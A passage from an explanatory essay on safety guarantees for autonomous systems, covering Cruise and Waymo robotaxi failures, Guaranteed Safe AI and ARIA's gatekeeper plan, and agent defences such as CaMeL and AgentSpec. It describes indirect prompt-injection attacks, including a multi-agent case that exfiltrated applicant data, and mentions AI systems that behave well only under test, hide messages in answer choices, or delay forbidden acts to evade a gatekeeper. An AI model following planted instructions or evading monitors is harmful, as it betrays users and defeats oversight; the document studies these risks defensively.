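Even this calculation is optimistic. It treats every hour as alike, although cities, seasons and software change. It also counts an hour as clean only if no assumption failed, but an assumption can fail without the monitor raising an alarm. Finally, it assumes the hours are independent, but a single storm or power cut can affect every car in a city at once.

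### Two failures in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath. The car travelled about 20 feet (six metres) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) before stopping again, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's permits.

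When Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars that November, it explained that the car's collision detector had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

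The manoeuvre was thus a fallback, and it added to her injuries because it relied on the false assumption that nobody was under the car. The car had a component for detecting collisions, but it misinterpreted an unusual scene. Staying still is often dangerous on a busy road, but it was the right response here. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would remain stationary after such a crash. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need between 30 million and 300 million miles without such a collision to show that the rate was lower than that.

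The second case involved Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening. Three days later, the company said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

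This time the cars recognised that something was unusual, and waited for help. The arrangement worked while requests were rare and came from different places at different times, but it can break down quickly. For example, 30 workers who each answer three requests a minute can handle 90 a minute. If 120 arrive every minute, 300 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and a new request will take more than three minutes to reach a worker. Each car's assumption that help would come quickly failed at the same time and for the same reason, so years of separate, uneventful requests would have revealed little about this risk.

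Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That makes the power cut a named variable in the system. A disaster that also brought down the mobile network would be a different problem, because the cars could no longer request help.

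## Proposals to verify powerful AI against a model of the world

Some researchers want to place much more capable AI systems, such as ones that run a power grid or design new medicines, inside an assured envelope. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in such systems. One reason is that a system might behave well only because it can tell it is being tested. The paper's 17 authors include Seshia, Wing, Omohundro and Tegmark, so some of them knew very well how difficult it is to model the physical world.

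They use the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" for any design with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. It takes the place of E.
- The safety specification Φ states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system satisfies Φ in the world model.

The verifier can check individual outputs, such as a plan or a piece of code, so nobody has to understand the network that produced them. Φ can also allow a small probability of harm, as Martinez Suñe pointed out in reply to Dickson, who thought proponents were promising a zero failure rate.

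### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives examples from each scale.

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics soundly |
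| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 4: logical formulas in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: estimates that would become correct if the program ran forever | 9: a limit that the true probability of failure never exceeds |

Suppose the true chance of failure is one in a million. A level 6 verifier that estimates it from 10,000 random runs will probably find no failures and report zero. More runs would improve the estimate, but nobody can tell how wrong the current one is. A level 9 verifier might report an upper limit of one in 1,000, which is far too pessimistic but safe to rely on, provided the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

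Level 5 uses no world model, and Φ has to hold in every possible world. "The controller never requests more than 100 volts" can meet this standard because it concerns only the controller's output, but "Nobody gets an electric shock" cannot, because it depends on what is connected to the wires. Level 5 is therefore of little use for physical safety, although it is the only level that no missing variable can affect.

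### The gatekeeper workflow

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, started a programme in 2024 to build such a system. Its director set out the plan in Dalrymple (2024), *Safeguarded AI*. The plan centres on a gatekeeper, which lets an AI system act only within agreed limits. Balancing an electricity grid was one of the proposed applications, and the workflow for it might look like this:

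1. Engineers describe the grid in a formal language that people can read. AI models help by extracting data from spreadsheets, drawings and scientific papers and by proposing equations, and human experts audit the result.
2. The people affected decide what risk is acceptable. Φ might limit the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. Engineers turn a general-purpose AI model into a controller that is easier to verify, for example by making it smaller. When the verifier finds a case that violates Φ, they add it to the training data.
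4. Another AI model searches for a certificate. This typically proves that if the grid is in a certain condition now, the probability of some later condition lies within a stated range. A simple program, which has itself been formally verified, checks the certificate.
5. The controller goes into service with a monitor that compares measurements with the model. A backup controller takes over when the main one fails verification. It performs less well, but satisfies Φ in a wider variety of situations.

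The last step uses designs from earlier sections, and Dalrymple cites the Black-Box Simplex architecture as one option. The new part is the plan to have AI do most of the modelling and proving.

The programme was less ambitious about open-ended environments than its name suggests. An early application had to concern something that scientists already understood and could measure, and that was not too sensitive to its starting conditions. The difficulty was supposed to come from the number of parts. Dalrymple listed robots in human environments as a possible area, but they fit these criteria poorly. He also relaxed the standard of proof in a revised plan, which accepted level 7 verifiers. These combine level 6 estimates with a deliberate search for failures, but still give no reliable limit after a finite time.

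### Probabilities for what the modellers don't know

If engineers are unsure which model is right, they can keep several and give each a probability. The overall risk is then

P(harm) = sum over all models M of P(M) × P(harm if M is right)

| Model | Probability that it is right | Chance of harm if it is | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.000009 |
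| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The total is about 0.00011, and about 91% of it comes from the least likely model. An engineer who used only the best model would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 100.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and the controller provably satisfies Φ in the model for n steps, then it will satisfy Φ in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a million and one step per second, the guaranteed probability over a day is only about 92%. Engineers still have to justify the value of ε, which is as hard as establishing how often a proof's assumptions fail.

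Sometimes there is no good reason to choose any particular probability. An engineer may know that a factory might switch on its furnaces tonight, but have no records to estimate how likely this is. Using 50% would imply knowledge that the engineer doesn't have. Dalrymple proposes using a set of probabilities and requiring Φ to hold for every member. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2, and the chance of a blackout when the furnaces come on is 0.001, the verifier uses the worst case and calculates a risk of at most 0.0002. If the engineer knows nothing about the factory, the range runs from 0 to 1 and the upper bound on the risk rises to 0.001.

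Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for people, because an accurate and readable model of human behaviour may be impossible. The model lists what each person might do, and the verifier checks every possibility. For a street, this raises the modeller's dilemma again.

### A variable missing from every model

Suppose thousands of homes install batteries that start charging as soon as the price of electricity falls below a certain level. The batteries all start at the same moment, and none of the engineers' models includes them.

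Assigning probabilities to models doesn't help here. When new data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability by how well that model predicted the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A model that nobody included starts with a probability of zero, so multiplying leaves it at zero. The calculation can even hide the problem. If models A and B start out equally likely, and some strange measurements had a chance of one in a million under A and one in a billion under B, the program will give A a probability of 99.9%, although both models predicted the measurements very badly.

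In theory, engineers could avoid this by including every possible model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such exact calculations are usually impractical, and propose approximating them with neural networks or random sampling. But an approximation may leave out the model with the batteries.

Sets of possibilities do better. Suppose the model allows demand to rise by up to 1,000 megawatts in a minute for any reason. As with wet leaves in the braking proof, the proof can then cover batteries even though the model doesn't mention them. If demand is otherwise steady, it holds when the batteries add 600 megawatts in that minute but not when they add 1,500.

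The monitor would then detect a rise that the model rules out, but possibly too late. The first batteries might have added 100 megawatts and later ones 400. Both rises are within the model's limit, so a monitor that checks only the limit would have raised no alarm. Engineers could set an earlier alarm at 700 megawatts and accept more false alarms. But if a manufacturer switched on the charging feature in every home with one software update, even the earlier alarm would give no warning.

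A capable AI system can also make errors in a model more dangerous. Suppose the model lists 1,000 cables and overstates the capacity of one. A human operator might seldom overload that cable, but a controller that searches for the cheapest plan will send as much power through it as the model allows, because the extra capacity seems free. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that specifications must be very accurate if a strong planner optimises against them. The same reasoning applies to the world model.

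Monitoring also depends on still being able to intervene. A backup controller can take over a grid, but a molecule can't be recalled once a laboratory has made and released it.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a program that tests software with randomly generated inputs and has about a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said he likes formal verification and wants it to be one approach among several, but its advocates promise too much. He said of the three-part design that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather advocates spent the time working out directly what could go wrong and why.

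He also argued that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large to verify. This is a good objection to any plan that requires a proof about such a network, since even the largest network in the 2026 verification competition was much smaller. But it doesn't apply if the verifier checks only the network's outputs.

One reply to the main objection, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage, but not all approaches rely on the same assumptions. A test on a real street includes variables that nobody has named. Bahnam and colleagues, for example, discovered the problem with their racing drone's acceleration sensor only by flying it. A tester has to assume that future conditions will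 resemble those in the test, whereas a prover has to assume that the model contains everything that matters. It makes sense to use both methods, because they can fail in different ways.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can carry out a complicated harmful plan only if the world is predictable enough for the plan to work, in which case an accurate model should also be possible. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives this some support. However, people may be unable to audit the model that an agent's choices reveal, and that model's estimates of rare events can be very poor. The argument also covers only deliberate plans, not accidents that an AI system causes because it predicts the world badly.

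Dalrymple has separately argued that a verifier can compute sound limits on probabilities in finite time, even for a model with infinitely many states. One method groups the states into a finite number of cells. For example, a power grid's frequency can take infinitely many values, but engineers could group the grid's states into three cells, called normal, low and blackout. Suppose that in any minute, whatever the exact frequency, the chance of moving from normal to low is at most 0.01 and the chance of moving from low to blackout is at most 0.02. If the grid cannot go straight from normal to blackout, the chance of a blackout within two minutes of a normal state is at most 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002. The true figure may be much lower. Smaller cells give a tighter limit but require more computing time.

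If the limit is too loose, the controller fails verification and never goes into service, so the project fails without causing harm. This is a good answer to the worry that such calculations are impossible. It doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds, because the limit is guaranteed to hold only in the model. Dalrymple thinks the hard part is creating a framework for building large world models out of smaller ones, and he doesn't expect existing model checkers to scale.

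### Ammann's reply and its limits

Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, responded to Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model has to be sound, meaning everything it implies is true, but doesn't have to be complete. For example, a model can correctly imply that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

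Ammann's most ambitious example concerns viruses. Hatfield-Dodds had said that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't even know what all of human DNA does. Ammann replies that a program could compare each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair would let the virus in, without simulating the whole body. If no pair would, the virus cannot infect anyone. The check is an over-approximation, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

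This makes the problem much smaller, though Ammann accepts that it is still beyond current capabilities. It also shows how a proof can leave out a relevant variable. The argument depends on a complete list of surface proteins and of the ways a virus can enter a cell. Even a correct proof that a virus cannot infect people would not establish that a DNA sequence is harmless, because the sequence might code for a toxin.

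Ammann's other example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulator that models the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, so a rough model can be good enough for strong performance. But as she says, nobody has proved a limit on how far the springs depart from the real rubber, so the example doesn't show that engineers can find a model that is both sound and useful.

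One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* dismissed the idea that sound models could support any useful conclusions, and added that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second claim is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that a monitor can check. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. This question is harder to answer, because one danger she wants to contain is an AI system that can manipulate people.

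Part of her solution is to limit what the AI system can communicate. If the verifier accepts an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one, the system can either give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers are acceptable, its choice among them can carry up to ten bits, enough for a very short hidden message. Requiring a unique answer therefore restricts manipulation without any model of psychology. But few practical tasks have a single correct answer, and that answer can still be unsafe if the world model is wrong.

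Ammann therefore considers the approach suitable for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She also excludes AI systems that could discover new physical principles by computation alone. Such systems might find and use variables that no human modeller knows about, so by excluding them she concedes much of the objection for the most capable systems.

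### ARIA changes course

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, up to five teams received funding for three and a half months of work on full proposals. ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed.

Dalrymple gave his reasons in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, showed the same trend. He now expected these models to gain many of the necessary skills without a dedicated project, and thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen none of the teams.

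In a new version of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, by then the programme's director, reports that the £18 million went instead to software tools that AI systems can use to write models, specifications and proofs. She also judged that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers, on which the original strategy depended, had become less likely. Dalrymple had hoped to persuade governments and companies to use very powerful AI only inside verified systems, by arguing that this would take less than 15 years and still deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

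The cancellation doesn't show whether gatekeepers are feasible. ARIA stopped the machine-learning work before the main project began, so nobody had built a gatekeeper that then failed. Dalrymple's expectation about general-purpose models doesn't show that gatekeepers are feasible, because it was a forecast about the AI's skills rather than the accuracy of world models. ARIA had planned to test the central claim by demonstrating, at least in simulation, a learned controller with verified safety limits that outperformed existing methods on a complex system. That test lost its dedicated team, although Ammann still hopes to fund physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup as the tools mature.

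ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and results come faster than in physical industries. Dalrymple's leading example in November 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control. There was also a precedent in HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by hired experts on real systems, among them a helicopter with people on board. The choice of cybersecurity also avoids much of the difficulty of modelling the physical world, though ARIA didn't give this as a reason. A firewall's environment consists mainly of messages, and the model can let an attacker send any message.

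### When proofs become cheap

Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions. Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a checker that can be only a few hundred lines long rejects any proof with an invalid step. Dalrymple adds that this makes a proof harder to cheat on than a set of tests, since a program can pass the tests and still be wrong in cases they don't cover.

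The labour that proofs used to require was a serious obstacle. Ammann cites the MirrorCode experiment, in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote, without human help, a 16,000-line program for analysing biological data, a job estimated to take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. At the rate of the original seL4 proof, verifying a program of that length would take about 37 person-years.

AI systems have become much better at finding proofs. On miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best systems' success rate rose from 26% to 63% in about a year, according to Ammann's 2025 reply. Her 2026 thesis also cites a November 2025 *Nature* paper by Hubert and colleagues on formal proofs at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad. These results don't show that AI can verify a system as large as seL4. They are also evidence only about finding proofs, because people had already written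 the miniF2F problems in a formal language.

The record of verified software supports Ammann's claim. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found came from wrong specifications or false assumptions, though a few were in the verification tools. These tools may need more scrutiny as proofs become easier to produce, because an AI system that tries millions of times to get a proof accepted is more likely to hit a fault in the proof checker.

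Specifications also become riskier if AI writes them. Suppose a train's doors must stay closed while it moves, and an AI system translates this requirement as "if the speed is above 0, the doors are closed". If the software stores speed in whole kilometres per hour and rounds down, the doors can open at 0.9 km/h. A proof that the software meets this specification would still be correct, and the checker would accept it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a translator on formal statements that an AI system has proved and that are useful in other proofs. That filter would remove many bad translations, but a statement like the one about the train doors could pass it.

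Proof can help find such mistakes when it takes little effort. An engineer could check whether the specification keeps the doors closed at 0.5 km/h and get a counterexample within seconds. ARIA is funding tools that look for surprising consequences like this one and show them to people. These tools work when someone can recognise that a consequence is wrong. They are much less useful when the model leaves out a variable, because none of the model's consequences mention it.

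Faster proofs could also reduce how much a model has to cover. If verifying a grid controller takes a year, the model has to allow for everything that may change on the grid during the years the controller is in use. If it takes a minute, engineers can update the model with the latest measurements and verify the controller again every hour. Dalrymple and colleagues propose such limited periods of operation, with a switch to a safe mode if the next verification fails. The model then has to cover only what can change within an hour, which makes it much easier to justify assuming tight limits on demand. It would still have to allow for changes that can happen within that hour, such as a software update that switches on every battery at once.

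## Enforcing rules on software agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, reading files or sending email. Its environment is open-ended, because a web page or an incoming message can contain any text at all. But the agent can act only through tools, which are functions that its developers have connected to the model. To send an email, the model has to produce a call such as

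send_email(recipient, subject, body)

and an ordinary program then carries it out. Engineers can put a check between the call and the tool. seL4's proof worked because user programs had only a few ways to affect the kernel, and a check on tool calls has the same advantage. A shield also blocks actions one at a time, but it has to work out what each action could lead to, whereas a rule on tool calls concerns only the call itself.

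The main threat is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. A web page might contain an instruction to forward the user's invoices to a certain address. The model receives both the user's request and the page as text, and it sometimes follows the instructions on the page. Developers can train models to resist this, but training doesn't guarantee that they will.

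### Tracking where a value came from

Suppose a company adopts the rule that text from an untrusted web page may not determine the recipient of an email. To enforce it, a program outside the model labels every value with its origin. The program treats anything the user typed as trusted and anything a web tool returned as untrusted. A value computed from several others gets the label of the least trusted one. When the agent tries to send an email, the program checks the label on the recipient and ignores the address itself.

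These labels would be useless in an ordinary agent, where the same model reads the page and writes the whole call. Everything in the call may depend on the page, so the check would have to block every email.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), solves this by using two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

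1. A planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted text. It writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs this program and calls the tools. It keeps their results in labelled variables, which the planning model never sees.
3. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. Its answer goes into another labelled variable.
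4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the relevant policies. These are Python functions that examine the call and its labels and return "allow" or "deny".

With the rule about recipients, this gives the following results.

| User's request | Source of the address | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Email a summary of this page to anna@example.org | The request | Anna receives it, whatever instructions the page contains |
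| Email a summary of this page to its author | The page, which is genuine | Blocked |
| Email a summary of this page to its author | The page, where an attacker has changed the address | Blocked |

The check cannot distinguish a genuine address from a false one, so it blocks both. The user can still copy the genuine address into the request. Labels can also record who may read a value, so another policy could stop the agent from sending a private file to someone who isn't permitted to read it.

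### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan the interpreter follows, but it cannot add an action that the plan doesn't contain. If the plan contains one email, to Anna, no web page can cause a second one. An attacker may still cause the quarantined model to write a false summary, which Anna will then receive.

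The guarantee also depends on the interpreter and the labels being correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that features of Python make programs hard to analyse and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the original CaMeL paper listed its lack of formality as a limitation. CaMeL's guarantee therefore rests on an argument from its design, not on a machine-checked proof like seL4's.

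Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. They built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the sending agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request, and the sending agent's planning model added an email to the outsider. Each agent kept to its plan, but the assumption that requests are trustworthy was false for the sending agent. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data separately and using an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing a tool's output.

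They then tested five models on 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the fix. Without CaMeL, the rate ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model, to zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model tested. For the strongest models, the benefit of CaMeL is therefore the guarantee, which doesn't depend on which attacks are tested.

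### How many tasks the agent still completes

On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test for groups of agents, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any policies, so the reduction comes from planning in advance. The planning model has to write code that handles each tool's output before receiving any, and the researchers had to describe the format of every output beforehand. Some requests don't suit this design at all, such as asking an agent to do whatever an email requests, because the plan would have to come from untrusted text.

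Policies can stop more tasks from being completed. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, the usual test for prompt injection, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The run included no attacks, but CaMeL completed only 49 tasks and blocked at least 17. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports 29 of 97 tasks completed for an adapted version of CaMeL and 59 for SecureClaw. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL in that test. Neither set of results includes an unprotected agent, and the set-ups differ, so the figures don't show exactly how many tasks the protection prevents. But they are hard to reconcile with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of unprotected agents.

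### Rules that users write themselves

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules with three main parts. For a money transfer, a rule might be:

- Trigger: the agent is about to transfer money.
- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
- Enforcement: ask the user to confirm.

A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or make the model reconsider. The language has no built-in definition of a family member, so someone has to supply a function that checks whether a person is one, perhaps by looking the name up in a list.

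In one test, an agent directed a robot. Without rules, it completed 58.62% of harmless tasks and up to 79% of hazardous ones, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it completed 54.26% of harmless tasks and no hazardous ones. One rule stopped the robot from pouring liquid on anything missing from a list of objects that may get wet, so it could water a houseplant but not a laptop. If the list leaves out a harmless object, the robot is needlessly blocked from pouring liquid on it. With a list of forbidden objects instead, the robot could pour water on any device that nobody had thought to include.

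Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result of zero shows that the enforcement works, but not that the rules would cover hazards nobody had described. The rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the robot from examples caught only about 71% of the hazardous cases.

| | CaMeL | AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|
| What the design guarantees | Untrusted text cannot add actions to an agent's plan, and no call can break a policy | The rule's check runs before every action that triggers it |
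| What people must specify | The format of each tool's output, which sources to trust, who may read what, and the policies | The triggers, the functions that test each condition, and the responses |

Rules about a single call also don't cover requirements on a whole task, such as "close or escalate every incident ticket you open". Nikolaou and colleagues handle these by model checking. Since CaMeL's plan is a program, their tool can turn it into a finite graph and check every path before the agent does anything. In one test, the tool caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, though the researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. The tool assumes that a loop can repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. It also cannot check facts unknown before the run, such as who currently has access to a file.

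### From actions to meaning

A program can check the rule "send no file from outside this folder" because the agent's call to send a file names the file. The program finds the file's true location and compares it with the folder. But an agent could get around this check by reading a forbidden file and pasting its contents into an email. Labels that follow the contents when they are copied would catch this.

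The call alone doesn't show whether an agent has broken the rule "Do not mislead the reader." Suppose an agent emails investors that a drug succeeded in two trials. If the drug failed in five others, the sentence is true but misleading. To detect this, the check would need information about the other trials and about what the investors already know, since the same email would not mislead someone who had read all seven reports.

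Engineers can ask another language model to judge each email, but the check is then a learned component without a proof, like the classifier in the filter for spilled sweets. They can also enforce a narrower rule, such as attaching the full list of trials to every email about the drug. A program can check that the list is attached, and the rule would prevent the omission in the example, but an agent could still describe the trials misleadingly.

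Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification of a concept like "harm" can ever be complete. Let O be the right answer about whether something is harmful, and let S be the specification. Young's claim is that

I(O; S) < H(O)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone consults the specification, and I(O; S) is the part of it that the specification removes. Information theory alone guarantees only that the specification cannot remove more than all of the uncertainty. The claim that some always remains comes from Young's premise that such concepts are ambiguous or depend on context. That premise is plausible for "harm" and "misleading", but the formula doesn't prove it.

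Rules on actions also depend on a suitable interface. Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that click(x, y) might log in or delete data, depending on what is at that position. A policy therefore has no recipient or file name to examine. The researchers adapted CaMeL's planning to such agents, but without data policies. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete unprotected, the protected agent completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts.

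### A limit that remains in a fully known world

Some agents write programs and run them. A gatekeeper that has to approve each program from its code alone faces a limit unrelated to missing variables. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) assumes that the rules, the tools and the world never change and that the gatekeeper knows them all. The rule is that a program must never perform one forbidden act, such as opening a safe. A rulebook is checkable if every program it approves has a certificate that a computer can verify in finite time.

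The proof starts from Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If a program does stop, running it long enough will confirm that. If some procedure could also confirm that a program never stops, for every such program, a computer could alternate between steps of the program and steps of the procedure until one of them finished. This would determine whether any given program stops, contradicting Turing's result. So no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does.

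Some programs search for a solution to a puzzle and stop only if they find one. For any such program, we can write a second program that runs the search and opens the safe if the search stops. The second program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. If a checkable rulebook approved every safe program and no unsafe one, a computer could try possible certificates for the second program one by one, and would find a valid one exactly when the search never stops. It could therefore confirm every search that runs forever, which is impossible.

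For example, a program could search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture states that there is no such number, but nobody has proved it. The program is short and easy to read, and it passes every test anyone has time to run, but nobody can certify that it will never open the safe.

Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because running one for long enough will always show that it is unsafe. Pérez-Acle credits this construction to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues, and extends the analysis to other rules. For the rule "always answer eventually", no checkable rulebook can cover all the programs that comply, and none can cover all those that don't.

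Franco and Gershenson (2026) apply the same idea to agents in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. Their example is an agent that runs one program and, if it finishes, runs a dangerous one. No algorithm can predict for every input whether this agent will run the dangerous program. If the agent's memory and running time have fixed limits, an algorithm can find the answer, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

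### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a rulebook that approves all safe programs, but a gatekeeper doesn't have to approve them all. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work whenever a checkable list contains every program it must allow and no forbidden ones. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel, works this way, admitting only programs it can prove safe. A company could similarly limit its agents to a simple language without unlimited loops, though this would exclude some useful programs.

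Engineers can also block a forbidden act when a program attempts it. CaMeL's policies do this for tool calls, so there is no need to predict whether a program will ever make a forbidden call. Some of AgentSpec's rules for agents that write code inspect the code before it runs, so the theorem applies to them, and they will miss some dangerous programs or stop some harmless ones. Blocking can enforce a prohibition, but it can't enforce a requirement that a program produce an answer.

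A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for the full time. But if the gatekeeper always finishes early, a program could run the same check on itself and then do the opposite of the predicted behavior. Such a gatekeeper is therefore wrong about some program, unless it sometimes gives no verdict.

Such programs seem to be rare among random ones. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with four to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% of them were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30% of the longest unsafe programs. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs, and a 128-step test missed none. These figures exclude programs that the analysis could not show to be either safe or unsafe.

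Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction arises in adversarial cases rather than typical ones. The simulations don't estimate how often a real agent would write such a program, because agents don't choose instructions at random. A capable agent trying to get past a gatekeeper could write one deliberately, for instance by delaying the forbidden act until after the test.
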